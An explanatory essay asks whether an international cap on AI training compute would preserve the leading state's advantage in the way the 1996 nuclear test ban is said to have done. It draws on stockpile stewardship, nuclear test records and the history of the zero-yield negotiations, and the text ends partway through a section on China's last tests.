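# Would a cap on training compute preserve the AI leader's advantage, as the nuclear test ban is said to have done?

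## The argument and the terms it uses

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids its parties to set off nuclear explosions. By then, a few states had tested nuclear weapons hundreds of times, and most had never tested any. On one reading, the treaty preserved this difference, because the states that had tested most kept their measurements, designs and computers, and other states could not catch up by testing.

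Researchers have since proposed an international limit on the computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and the claim made about the test ban can also be made about this limit. The state whose developers have the most capable models (the leader) would still have those models, and the data behind them, when the limit began. Its developers could keep improving what they had. A rival state whose developers are behind (the trailing power) could not reach the same level through training. At present the leader is the United States and the trailing power is above all China.

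### What the test ban forbids

Article I of the treaty, as printed in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids each party to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". A party must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and must not encourage or take part in them elsewhere. The words "any other" rule out explosions for civil purposes. China tried for much of the negotiation to keep a right to peaceful explosions but eventually dropped the demand.

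Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, explains that the major negotiating parties understand the ban to cover any experiment that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction, however small the yield. The ban permits "subcritical" experiments, which use fissile material but do not produce such a reaction.

The treaty does not define an explosion. American negotiators decided at the outset that a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause trouble. The US government's analysis of the article, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, lists work that the ban does not prohibit: computer modelling, research on the properties of materials, subcritical experiments, and fusion experiments in which lasers or particle beams heat pellets a few millimetres across. On the American understanding,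 a state may also design, produce, remanufacture and modify weapons and replace their parts, so long as nothing explodes. Much of this work is part of what American officials call stockpile stewardship, which means keeping nuclear weapons reliable without explosions.

Preparing for a test is also lawful. Negotiators rejected a proposal to ban preparations as unnecessary, hard to define and costly to verify. The United States also objected because it wanted to be able to resume testing if it ever withdrew. This objection concerns breakout, which means leaving or violating an agreement and building the forbidden thing before others can respond. The treaty does not cover the use of nuclear weapons in war, or require a state to give up warheads or the records of earlier tests.

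The test ban treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996 and is still not in force. It will take effect 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it, according to *Text of the Treaty*, a summary by the CTBTO, the organisation building the treaty's monitoring network. Nine of those ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine states: the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Worldwide, 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified, according to *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026).

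Kimball writes that every signatory already has a duty not to act against the treaty's object and purpose, though inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force. The United States last tested in September 1992, and only North Korea has tested in this century. So "the test ban" in the comparison with AI is a treaty that is not yet in force, together with a practice of restraint. That restraint is under some strain. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis", without making clear whether he meant explosions.

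### How developers train a model, and what a cap would count

The AI models at issue are neural networks, which are very large calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training a model means adjusting its weights to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) this takes, where each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication.

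FLOP measures a total amount of computation, as miles measure the distance a car has driven, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at a precision common in AI work. Running continuously at full speed, one H100 would need about 32 years to complete 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros). Developers use thousands of chips at once to complete training runs of that size.

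Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and other data, typically by predicting the next fragment of text, and the training program corrects the weights after each batch of predictions. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. Post-training is any training after that. Developers may show the model examples of good answers, or they may use reinforcement learning, in which they set it problems, score its attempts, and adjust the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely.

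Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Developers have the teacher answer a large number of questions, then train the student to produce similar answers. The student can gain much of the teacher's skill with far less computation than it took to train the teacher.

Inference is the running of a model after its training is over. The weights no longer change, but each answer requires computation, and a model that runs longer on a hard problem uses more. This inference compute is separate from training compute.

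A compute cap is a rule that forbids training runs above a stated number of floating-point operations (FLOP). An early use of the phrase comes from a draft treaty that Andrea Miotti co-wrote. The forum post *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap* gives the treaty's main provision as a ban on developing AI systems above a threshold. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would rather limit capabilities directly, but that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Operations are comparatively easy to define and measure.

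Two caps set at the same number can permit different models, depending on which computation they count. A pretraining cap counts only the first stage of training. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes a wider count that adds the computation spent on fine-tuning (a form of post-training) to the original model's total. Suppose the limit is 10^27 FLOP, the figure in his example, and a developer has spent 8 × 10^26 on pretraining and wants to spend another 3 × 10^26 on fine-tuning. A pretraining cap would allow the resulting model, but Aguirre's count would put it over the limit at 1.1 × 10^27. He also counts the training of a teacher model toward the total of any student distilled from it, so even a small student of a very large model could exceed the cap.

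Scher and colleagues set one limit for training runs in general and a lower one for post-training, and they count any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. Such a model is a pre-cap model, whether or not its original training exceeded the new limit. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) study a limit on pretraining and warn that governments may later need to cover post-training or inference as well. Aguirre would limit inference from the start, at 10^20 FLOP per second in his example, which is roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s.

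### Training caps, export controls and chip limits

Governments have other ways to restrict computation, and the comparison with the test ban does not apply to them in the same way.

Export controls restrict who may buy chips. The United States uses them against China, and they are unequal by design, since American developers remain free to train models of any size. A state can show that they favour the leader without an analogy to the test ban. A compute cap is more puzzling because it would hold both sides to the same limit and might still favour one of them.

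A chip limit restricts how much hardware an actor may own or run without supervision. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a ceiling of 5,000 trillion FLOP per second, which would allow an actor five H100s. Such a limit slows everything the actor does with its chips, including inference, whereas a cap on training compute lets an actor run a finished model on as many chips as it can get.

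The measures can work together. Scher and Thiergart distinguish finding the chips from checking that nobody uses them for a large training run, and say the first makes the second possible. Scher and colleagues would ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the chip limit makes secretly breaking the training cap impractically slow. Their agreement also includes export controls, aimed mainly at states that stay outside it. The argument about preserving a lead concerns the training cap, so the effects of any added chip limits or export controls need separate treatment.

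### What it means to freeze a lead

A qualitative lead is an advantage in how good each weapon or model is, rather than in how many a state has. A warhead that yields more energy for its weight and a model that solves harder problems are both qualitative improvements. Building another warhead of the same type or running more copies of an old model only adds quantity. The CTBT's preamble draws on this distinction when it refers to constraining the "qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons".

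People who say that a ban "freezes" a lead can mean at least three things. Here, L is the capability of the leader's best model on some agreed scale, T is that of the trailing power's best model, and G is the gap, L − T. Suppose the gap is 10 points when the cap begins.

The first meaning is a constant gap. Both sides stand still or advance by the same amount, so G is still 10 after five years.

The second is a permanent gap, which the trailing power can never close while the cap lasts. G may shrink to 4 points or widen to 20, but it never reaches zero. A ban could have this effect by blocking a step that the trailing side has yet to take. Kimball describes the test ban as doing something similar to states with little testing experience, by keeping them from progressing from simple fission bombs to boosted designs and then to two-stage thermonuclear ones.

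The third meaning is a gap that grows more slowly than it would without the cap. For example, G might reach 25 points after five years of open competition but only 15 under the cap. The leader would be further ahead than when the cap began, but the trailing power would be better off than with no agreement. Measuring the gap under the cap isn't enough to show that the cap slowed its growth, because nobody can observe how large the gap would have been without it.

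As long as the leader's initial lead stays constant, it also persists. The third meaning is independent of the other two in that it can be true while the gap widens every year. A trailing power that fears a freeze in the first or second sense objects to being held down. In the third sense, it would have to object that another agreement or course of events would serve it even better.

The answer also depends on whether one measures the gap in capability or in time. If both sides gain 20 points a year, a 10-point lead equals six months. If a cap halves the pace on both sides, the same lead equals a year. The capability gap is unchanged, but the trailing power takes twice as long to reach the leader's current level.

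### The argument in four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. The test ban left states with more test data (measurements and design experience from past nuclear explosions) better able to keep and improve their weapons.
2. A compute cap would leave the leader's pre-cap models and data in use.
3. The leader could go on improving those models under the cap.
4. The trailing power could not soon obtain equivalents.

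Conclusion: the cap preserves the leader's advantage, and the trailing power therefore has reason to be suspicious of it.

The first premise is historical, and it has defenders today. Losey (2025) reported in *Experts* that when Trump announced new tests, specialists objected that other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. The difference in experience is large. By Kimball's tally, the United States has conducted 1,030 tests, the Soviet Union and Russia 715, and China 45. The premise has two parts, because maintaining an old weapon and improving it are different tasks, and test data could be worth more for one than for the other.

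The rule permits inference on models trained before the cap. Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current AI, and *The Closing Window* (2026), which takes up their scheme, justifies this on the grounds that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous. The permission would be harder to defend if developers had already built a model that was dangerous to run, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then have to control inference as well as training.

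The third premise depends partly on the counting rules, because a cap that excluded post-training would give the leader more room than one that included it. It also depends on how much developers can achieve without a large training run, through better methods or by letting a model work longer on each problem.

The fourth is a claim about time. A trailing power might train an equivalent model under the cap with more efficient methods, distil one from the leader's outputs, or steal the weights. "Soon" should be judged against how long the cap lasts and how long the leader's models stay useful. If a cap lasts twenty years and equivalents arrive within the first year, the leader gets little more than a head start.

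Some people who want a cap expect the leader to lose its advantage. Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of the agreement they propose that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

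## What test data and simulation were worth once testing stopped

The first premise is that states with more test data were better able to maintain and improve their weapons under the ban. This can be true only if records of past tests can partly replace new tests. They can, because physicists use them to check the computer programs that predict how a warhead will perform.

### How old explosions support a simulation

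A modern warhead usually has two stages. In the first stage, called the primary, chemical explosives crush a plutonium core (the pit) until it undergoes a runaway chain reaction. Energy from the primary then sets off the second stage, called the secondary, which produces most of the yield.

A simulation code divides the warhead into small cells and calculates how pressure, temperature and nuclear reactions change in each cell over tiny time steps. Most of the equations are standard physics, but they contain quantities that theory does not fix, such as how strongly plutonium resists compression at extreme pressure and how much neighbouring materials mix as they implode. Laboratory experiments narrow the possible values but do not reproduce every condition inside an exploding weapon, so physicists still have to choose which values to use.

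Old tests help physicists choose values for the uncertain quantities in their simulation codes. For example, if a code contains one such quantity, k, they could use the measured yields from ten tests to set it.

1. They simulate seven of the ten devices and adjust k until the computed yields come as close as possible to the measured ones. This is calibration.
2. They leave k alone and simulate the other three devices.
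3. If the three predictions are accurate, they use the code on a device that nobody has exploded. If the predictions are wrong, the code is missing something and they look for it.

The second step matters because anyone can match a few measurements with enough adjustable quantities, but it is harder to predict results that weren't used in the adjustment.

The code is then more reliable for designs close to the tested ones. If the ten devices weighed between 200 and 400 kilograms, it can be trusted more for a 300-kilogram device of similar construction than for a 100-kilogram one. The value of k that suited the heavier devices may be wrong for the lighter one, and effects too small to notice in the heavier devices may determine whether the lighter one works. More computing power would not fix this, because the code would still use the same value of k.

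According to *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a National Research Council study, simulation was the main design method even when the United States was still testing. When testing stopped, designers could no longer check their predictions by exploding the next device.

### Judging an old part and its replacement

American laboratories express their confidence in a warhead as the ratio of a margin, M, to an uncertainty, U. The margin is the difference between the best estimate of some quantity and the threshold it must reach. The uncertainty is how far off the estimate and the threshold might be. According to the National Research Council, a ratio well above one means high confidence, and a ratio close to or below one means lower confidence.

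Here is an example with invented numbers. A secondary needs at least 7 units of energy from its primary. For a new warhead, the code predicts 10 units, so the margin is 3. If the uncertainty is 1, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3.

Years later, inspectors open a warhead of this type and find a crack in one part. The physicists add the crack to the simulation, which now predicts 9 units, so the margin falls to 2. The uncertainty also grows, say to 2, because no warhead in the old tests had such a crack. The ratio is now 1, and the laboratory decides to replace the part.

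The replacement part is made in a different factory, decades after the original. If its shape and material closely match the old specification, the prediction returns to 10 and the margin to 3. Small differences in manufacture might leave the uncertainty at 1.2, which gives a ratio of margin to uncertainty of 2.5, so the laboratory can accept the part without a test explosion.

Old tests inform this judgement by showing that the original design worked, calibrating the code that assesses the crack, and helping to establish that the threshold is 7 rather than 8. A state without such tests could run the same calculation, but its values for U would be larger.

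### How many tests each state carried out

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy organisation, gives these totals in a table it updated in December 2024.

| State | Tests | Most recent test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,032 | 23 September 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 24 October 1990 |
| France | 210 | 27 January 1996 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 26 November 1991 |
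| China | 45 | 29 July 1996 |
| India | 3 | 13 May 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | 30 May 1998 |
| North Korea | 6 | 3 September 2017 |

The United States and the Soviet Union conducted about 85 percent of all nuclear tests. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, 528 of the world's tests took place in the atmosphere.

Tallies differ slightly because they follow different counting rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016), a background report for members of the US Congress, takes its figure of 1,030 American tests from the Natural Resources Defense Council. That figure excludes 24 joint tests with Britain, which appear in the British total. Our World in Data's *Number of nuclear weapons tests* describes another rule, which counts simultaneous explosions as one test. India's three explosions on 11 May 1998 therefore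 count once, as do Pakistan's five on 28 May. If each explosion counted separately, each country would have six tests.

Some very small experiments are missing from the official test totals. A hydronuclear experiment starts a chain reaction that releases no more energy than the chemical explosive around it. The National Research Council cites Russian statements that the Soviet Union conducted about 90 of these up to 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian minister of atomic energy, classed experiments yielding less than one ton as laboratory work and left them out of his catalogue of Soviet tests. The United States conducted 46 hydronuclear experiments during the 1958–1961 testing moratorium, and President Eisenhower designated them as something other than weapon tests.

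The dates when Russia and China stopped testing are also less certain than the table suggests. The National Research Council warned in 2012 that nobody could rule out very small explosions at either country's test site without visiting it. The United States now accuses China of conducting a secret test in June 2020 and muffling it to weaken the seismic signal. China calls the accusation completely unfounded and a pretext for new American tests, according to a Reuters report cited by the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên in *Mỹ thử nghiệm nổ ngầm dưới lòng đất với mục đích gì?*.

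The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American warhead programme, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada on 30 September 2026. According to NNSA (2026), the experiment was non-nuclear and will help the United States detect low-yield nuclear explosions. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the allegation against China.

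### What additional tests buy

Repeating a test reduces random error, but each repetition helps less than the one before. If identical devices vary in yield by about 10 percent, the average of n tests has an error of roughly 10/√n percent, so four tests reduce the error to 5 percent and a hundred reduce it to 1 percent. Repetition also teaches physicists little about designs that differ from the one tested.

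Varied test data widen the range over which a simulation code's predictions can be trusted. Fifty tests of fifty related designs show how performance changes with size, shape and material, so a code that reproduces all fifty results has been checked more thoroughly than one that reproduces the same result fifty times.

Failed tests help locate the threshold. In the earlier example, the secondary needs 7 units from the primary. If every primary ever tested had produced at least 9, nobody would know whether 8 was enough. A test in which the primary produced 6 and the secondary failed would narrow the threshold to somewhere between 6 and 9. A state with a long record of tests will usually have more failures to learn from.

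Two episodes show what governments hoped to gain from a few more explosions. The American experiments of 1958 to 1961 addressed a safety problem in weapons already in production. A warhead should produce no significant nuclear yield if an accident detonates its explosive at a single point. The laboratories learned only after the moratorium began that some designs might not meet this requirement. They increased the amount of fissile material in small steps from one experiment to the next and compared each result with their prediction.

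France used its final series of nuclear tests, which began in 1995, to prepare for a future without testing. According to the French government's 2008 defence white paper, as quoted by the National Research Council, France could not guarantee identical copies of its existing warheads without testing them. It therefore validated a "robust warhead" concept in the final series and based the replacements on it. A few tests chosen for this purpose may have been worth more to France than many earlier ones.

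Raw test counts can mislead for other reasons. Some tests measured the effects of weapons on equipment or checked safety, and taught designers little about new weapons. British designers know more than their country's test total suggests, because they work closely with the American laboratories.

The value of another test also depends on what a state is trying to build. The National Research Council judged that a country with enough fissile material could confidently deploy a simple fission weapon without testing. India and Pakistan built militarily significant arsenals after a handful of tests. A state needs test explosions of several kilotons to be confident in a two-stage thermonuclear weapon of its own design. China has such weapons after 45 tests, which suggests that the first few dozen tests expand what a state can build more than going from 700 tests to 1,000 does.

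Experience also raises the value of later experiments. In the committee's comparison, a state with little test experience could use explosions below one ton to practise and gain confidence, while an experienced state could use them to settle some questions about its existing warheads and design codes, because it already has codes and records to compare the results with.

### The American stewardship programme

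President Clinton extended the American testing moratorium in July 1993 and promised to look for other ways to maintain confidence in the weapons, which led to the Stockpile Stewardship Program. Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command assess whether any problem with the stockpile requires an explosive nuclear test to resolve. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy constantly tests nuclear weapons in many other ways.

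Technicians first withdraw warheads from service and inspect them, X-raying some and taking others apart. The United States has done this since 1958, originally to catch manufacturing defects, but ageing became the larger concern as the warheads grew older. Laboratory studies of plutonium have since given some reassurance, putting the minimum lifetime of pits at 85 to 100 years.

The laboratories then use supercomputers to calculate how a defect would affect a warhead. During the testing years, designers could often treat a warhead as symmetrical and simulate it in two dimensions. Cracks and corrosion usually occur off-centre, so the laboratories needed detailed three-dimensional simulations. The National Research Council reports that the computing power available to weapons designers grew about a hundred-thousandfold between the mid-1990s and its 2012 study.

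Other facilities supply fresh measurements to compare with the codes:

- **Laser fusion.** The National Ignition Facility in California aims 192 laser beams at a small target and produces conditions similar to those in a nuclear explosion. Physicists use it to study how materials behave there and to check parts of the weapons codes. One of its main goals was ignition, meaning a fusion reaction that sustains its own burning, which it first achieved in December 2022.
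- **X-ray imaging of implosions.** At Los Alamos, a machine known as DARHT photographs a mock warhead as it implodes, with another material standing in for the plutonium. It takes images from two directions at right angles, which allows scientists to check the symmetry of the implosion. They can follow it almost to the moment when a real weapon would explode and compare the position of each component with the simulation.
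- **Subcritical experiments.** These compress real plutonium with chemical explosives, short of a self-sustaining reaction. The Congressional Research Service counts 28 in Nevada between 1997 and August 2014.

Each of these experiments covers only some of the materials or conditions of a complete nuclear explosion, and physicists rely on the codes and old test records to connect the results.

Finally, the programme refurbishes the warheads, which can be difficult even when the design is decades old. The W76, a submarine missile warhead, contains a material code-named Fogbank. American factories made it during the 1980s and stopped in the mid-1990s. When the W76 needed refurbishing, engineers needed substantial effort to recertify the production process and finished only in 2008. The National Research Council attributes the trouble to a loss of institutional memory. The original weapon had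 passed its nuclear tests, but the test data did not record how to make Fogbank.

The programme's budget line, Weapons Activities, received $8.846 billion in fiscal year 2016, and the administration requested $9.243 billion for 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service. But by 2012 the equipment for underground explosions was ageing and trained people were scarce, because Congress had cut or refused funds for test readiness for nearly a decade.

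### Russia, France, Britain and China

The National Research Council compared the other four programmes in 2012, with much more detail on some than on others.

Russia has two weapons design laboratories, at Sarov and Snezhinsk, and runs a programme similar to the American one. It also had an active production complex, while the United States could make only 6 to 10 new pits a year. Public statements suggested that Russia ran about six "non-explosive" experiments a year at its Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya. Soviet physicists had used tiny chain reactions to learn how plutonium and uranium behave under pressure, while the Americans used them only to check safety. The committee thought such experiments could help Russia maintain or modernise its stockpile, but were unlikely to produce new strategic capabilities that went beyond its experience from past tests.

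France has dismantled its Pacific test site. The French programme uses fast computers and an accelerator that takes X-ray images of weapon components, and in 2012 it was building a laser comparable to the National Ignition Facility. Britain has no test site, but it designs and makes most of the nuclear explosive part of its warheads. In 2010 the two governments agreed to share an X-ray facility at Valduc in France while keeping their nuclear forces separate.

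Outsiders know less about China. American defence officials said it had a complete weapons infrastructure that had operated for more than thirty years, and activity continued at the Lop Nor test site after 1996. A Chinese official told two committee members that China does not conduct hydronuclear experiments, and the committee saw no sign that China had earlier experience with them. The modernisation the committee could document was largely of missiles and submarines, which the test ban does not restrict, so it is poor evidence of how well Chinese simulation codes predict how a warhead will perform.

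### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies have examined the American position twice. The National Academy of Sciences published the first report, *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, in 2002, ten years after the last American nuclear test. According to a later summary by the National Research Council, the committee thought the United States could maintain its existing weapons if engineers stayed as close as possible to the original specifications, and it considered changes to the nuclear components risky.

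In 2012 the second committee found that the technical means of maintaining the stockpile were better than the 2002 report had anticipated. It judged that the United States could keep its weapons safe, secure and reliable "into the foreseeable future" without nuclear explosions, provided there was enough money and a national commitment to the work. The country would also need a strong scientific base, regular inspection of warheads, performance margins that were large relative to the uncertainties, modern factories and a capable workforce.

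Several of these conditions were in doubt at the time. The committee was "gravely concerned" about inspection, which for several years had not provided the data that design teams would need. Some production buildings were about fifty years old and at risk of closing for safety reasons. Some warheads had relatively low ratios of margin to uncertainty, though others had comfortable ones.

The favourable judgement rested partly on the laboratory directors, who told the committee that there was no evidence of a technical problem they could not resolve. The programme funds the directors' laboratories, but they openly reported delays and missing inspection data in their annual letters, and the committee could cite specific problems that the laboratories had found and solved.

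Some American officials were less willing to rely on stewardship. In 2007 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said that the United States might one day find a fault in a critical warhead that it could not diagnose or repair without a test. The 2012 study does not rule this out. The committee defined "foreseeable future" to mean that it could identify no development that would change its judgement, and it advised the United States to be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if such a development occurred.

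The committee also concluded that all experienced nuclear states can maintain and adapt their arsenals extensively without explosions, but can be confident only in weapons whose designs fall within the range they have already tested. It judged that Russia and China were unlikely to be able to deploy new types of strategic weapon outside their own test experience without several multi-kiloton explosions. A state could still build an untested weapon, but it could not be confident that the weapon would work.

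### Maintaining, modifying and creating a design

The committee divided changes to a warhead's nuclear parts into three kinds. Refurbishment keeps the old parts or replaces them with nearly identical ones. Reuse takes a pit or secondary from another warhead that has been in service. Replacement introduces parts based on tested designs, though they may differ from them in some respects. A new type of weapon lies outside the range of designs the state has tested.

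| Task | Example | What old tests contribute | Is an explosion necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain a design | Replace a cracked part with a nearly identical one | Direct evidence that the design works | Not in the committee's judgement |
| Modify a design | Use a pit from another warhead, or alter a part to increase the margin | Evidence on both sides of the change, so that the code interpolates | Usually not, though each case needs its own analysis |
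| Create a new type | Build a strategic warhead unlike any that the state has tested | A calibrated code that must extrapolate | Yes, for confidence in its performance |

By 2012 American officials were seriously considering reuse and replacement as well as refurbishment. The committee supported considering all three options for each warhead, but warned that some proposed safety features would require better scientific understanding than the laboratories then had. A modification can also make a weapon easier to maintain. For instance, a larger margin in the primary leaves more room for ageing, as long as the change adds less uncertainty than margin.

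A country can add a new weapon to its arsenal without developing a new type in this sense. The National Research Council concluded that the stewardship programme had organised the American test record well enough for the laboratories to recreate any weapon type the United States had tested, including types no longer in the stockpile. The council also thought Russia could almost certainly field new low-yield tactical weapons based on past designs.

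Whether a weapon counts as a modification or a new type therefore depends on what its builder has already tested. If the United States had once tested a compact warhead and China had never tested anything like it, an updated version would be a modification for the United States and a new type for China. A test ban would leave more designs open to the state with the more varied test record, though whether this preserved a country's lead also depends on what each state wanted to build.

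## Whether the test ban preserved the leaders' advantage

American officials had this kind of advantage in mind when they asked the Senate to ratify the treaty. In March 1998 John Holum, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a Senate subcommittee that the ban would effectively freeze all five declared nuclear states at their current level of weapons development. He said the United States would gain if every country had to stay where it was on the "nuclear weapons learning curve", because it had conducted about 1,000 tests, hundreds more than any other country, and had the best laboratories and computers (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and Nuclear Nonproliferation*, 1998).

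Thad Cochran, the subcommittee's chairman, noted that Russia and China had obtained advanced supercomputers, and asked whether they would really stop improving their weapons. Holum replied that the American programme was aiming for 100 billion operations a second, while the Russian and Chinese machines at issue could do 2 to 7 billion. He expected American designers to use even the faster computers only to confirm what they had already done, not to develop new designs. Because Russia and China had less computing power and fewer tests to draw on, he thought they were very unlikely to do better.

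Holum expected the ban to be a greater obstacle for countries that had no nuclear weapons. He thought they could build a simple fission bomb without tests, but nothing much more advanced.

Holum had reason to stress the American advantage, because he needed the votes of senators who doubted the treaty. But several governments that wanted to restrain the United States had already complained about the ban's effects in much the same terms.

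### The objections of India, Indonesia and Mexico

Rebecca Johnson reported on the test ban negotiations from Geneva and later wrote a history of them, *Unfinished Business* (2009), for the UN's disarmament research institute. It quotes Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican ambassador who chaired the talks in 1994, warning that technologically advanced nations reach a point where they can do without a weapon or a weapon-related activity, and then use a treaty to ban it for the rest of the world.

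To deal with this, Indonesia argued in 1994 that the treaty should also cover testing by supercomputer simulation, and in 1995 it formally proposed to prohibit all nuclear weapon testing, explosive or not. Such a ban would have removed most of the advantage that Holum later described, but it would have been very hard to verify, because a simulation doesn't shake the ground as an explosion does and looks from outside like any other use of a computer.

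India proposed a narrower change in June 1995. Its text kept the ban on nuclear explosions and added a ban on "any release of nuclear energy" caused by assembling or compressing fissile or fusion material. The addition would have affected the main substitutes for testing in different ways:

- A hydronuclear experiment releases a small amount of nuclear energy. Some governments hoped to treat such experiments as something other than explosions, but India's wording would have banned them whatever anyone called them.
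- A laser fusion experiment compresses a pellet of fusion fuel until it releases nuclear energy, so India's wording would have banned this too. The United States would have lost one of the main uses of its National Ignition Facility.
- A computer simulation releases no nuclear energy, and India's wording would have left it alone.

The proposal had flaws. India was interested in laser fusion, and the proposal's wording could have allowed peaceful nuclear explosions, which India said it opposed. Australian, British and German diplomats publicly derided the text. India offered to revise it and asked the sceptics for help, but Western delegations did not reply. They preferred an Australian draft, whose wording became the treaty's central obligation.

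In 1996 India complained that a ban on explosions left simulation and laboratory work open to the states that could afford it. The treaty's supporters had to bypass India to bring the text to the UN General Assembly. The assembly approved it by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya voting against, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

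India also had a more self-interested reason to find fault with the treaty. In late 1995 it was accused of preparing a test in Rajasthan, and it did test in 1998. That motive doesn't make its complaint less accurate. Two months before India's 1998 tests, Holum told the Senate that the United States would rely on stewardship instead of explosions, at a cost of $4.5 billion a year for ten years.

### How large an explosion each state wanted to keep

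In 1994 the five nuclear states publicly supported a comprehensive ban while privately discussing which explosions they might exempt. Johnson gives the yields each reportedly wanted to permit, in equivalent weight of TNT. The table also lists other freedoms the five sought, most of which they later gave up.

| State | Largest yield it wanted to permit | Other freedom it sought |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms | An easy way to withdraw after ten years |
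| United Kingdom | About 45 kilograms | Safety tests in exceptional circumstances |
| Russia | 10 tons | Possibly peaceful nuclear explosions |
| France | 100 to 300 tons | A safety test every five or ten years |
| China | Perhaps 500 tons | Peaceful nuclear explosions |

These figures come from reports of private meetings. China's figure is the least certain. Its diplomats refused to bargain over numbers, so 500 tons is only what others understood China to favour if there had to be a limit.

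The highest figure is almost 280,000 times the lowest. The American figure came from a safety rule, under which a warhead is acceptably safe if an accident has less than a one in a million chance of producing a nuclear yield above 1.8 kilograms. American officials regarded this as a margin for error and described their position as a zero-yield ban.

All the states that had tested less, except Britain, wanted to permit larger explosions. Britain had conducted no more tests than China, but it could draw on American knowledge and use the American test site. This is the pattern we would expect if test data can partly replace further tests. The United States could settle most questions from its records, while France had not yet perfected its simulations and wanted either more explosions or the data they would provide.

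What a state could learn would have depended on the size of the explosions permitted. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, physicists at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, calculated that explosions of 100 to 200 tons would allow designers to study fusion and partly check new boosted weapons, which could include the first stages of two-stage weapons. Boosted weapons use a little fusion fuel to raise the yield of the fission stage. A limit at the French or Chinese level would therefore have allowed some development of new warheads. Experiments with yields below 1.8 kilograms would have been useful mainly for safety, and only a state with good computer codes and records could have learned much else from them.

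The American military's position in 1995 is a large difficulty for this reading of the figures. The Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a limit of 500 tons, the same figure attributed to China, and some officials had earlier wanted 1,000 tons. The military apparently still saw significant value in new explosions after a thousand past tests. Robert Bell, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, supported the 500-ton limit partly because he thought it might end the argument among the five.

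The Department of Energy, which ran the weapons laboratories, opposed the limit and asked JASON, a panel of scientific advisers, to examine the question. The panel concluded in August 1995 that explosions below a kiloton would do little to keep the stockpile safe. The laboratories were divided. Some scientists wanted to keep testing, while others worked on the well-funded stewardship projects that the government had set up in 1994 partly to draw the laboratories away from testing.

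Public pressure also pushed governments towards a zero-yield ban. President Chirac announced in June 1995 that France would resume testing in the Pacific, and shoppers in several countries boycotted French wine. In the United States, campaigners collected more than 35,000 letters and persuaded 137 members of Congress to ask President Clinton for a complete ban. France accepted zero yield on 10 August, and Clinton did so the next day.

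Clinton's conditions show what the United States, as the leader, thought it needed in exchange. It would fund stewardship for the long term, maintain modern laboratories and keep a basic ability to resume testing. It would also consider leaving the treaty if officials could no longer certify an important type of weapon. Britain accepted a zero-yield ban in September. Russian officials were furious at Clinton's decision and did not formally accept a zero-yield ban until May 1996.

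Holum told the Senate that the only limit above zero that would have treated the five alike was one so large that the treaty would no longer have banned testing. Zero was at least the same rule for everyone, and it was easier to verify than a limit of a few kilograms, since inspectors would not have to judge the size of a tiny explosion. But it affected the five unequally, because the United States gave up experiments that its advisers considered marginal, while China gave up explosions that its scientists said they still needed.

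Governments without nuclear weapons pressed hardest for the zero-yield rule, and they wanted it to stop the nuclear states, including the United States, from developing new weapons. Even if the rule helped preserve the American lead, it doesn't follow that the United States designed it to do so.

### China's last tests and its decision to sign

China warned early in the talks that the more advanced nuclear states would use loopholes to keep improving their weapons. It proposed to ban any weapon test that released nuclear energy, however little, but to allow explosions for peaceful purposes such as engineering. This would have suited China well, because the ban would have stopped other states' small experiments while the exception could have allowed China further large explosions, from which its weapons designers might also have learned. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences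 on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, think the demand for peaceful explosions was probably meant both to keep open the option of more testing and to gain time.

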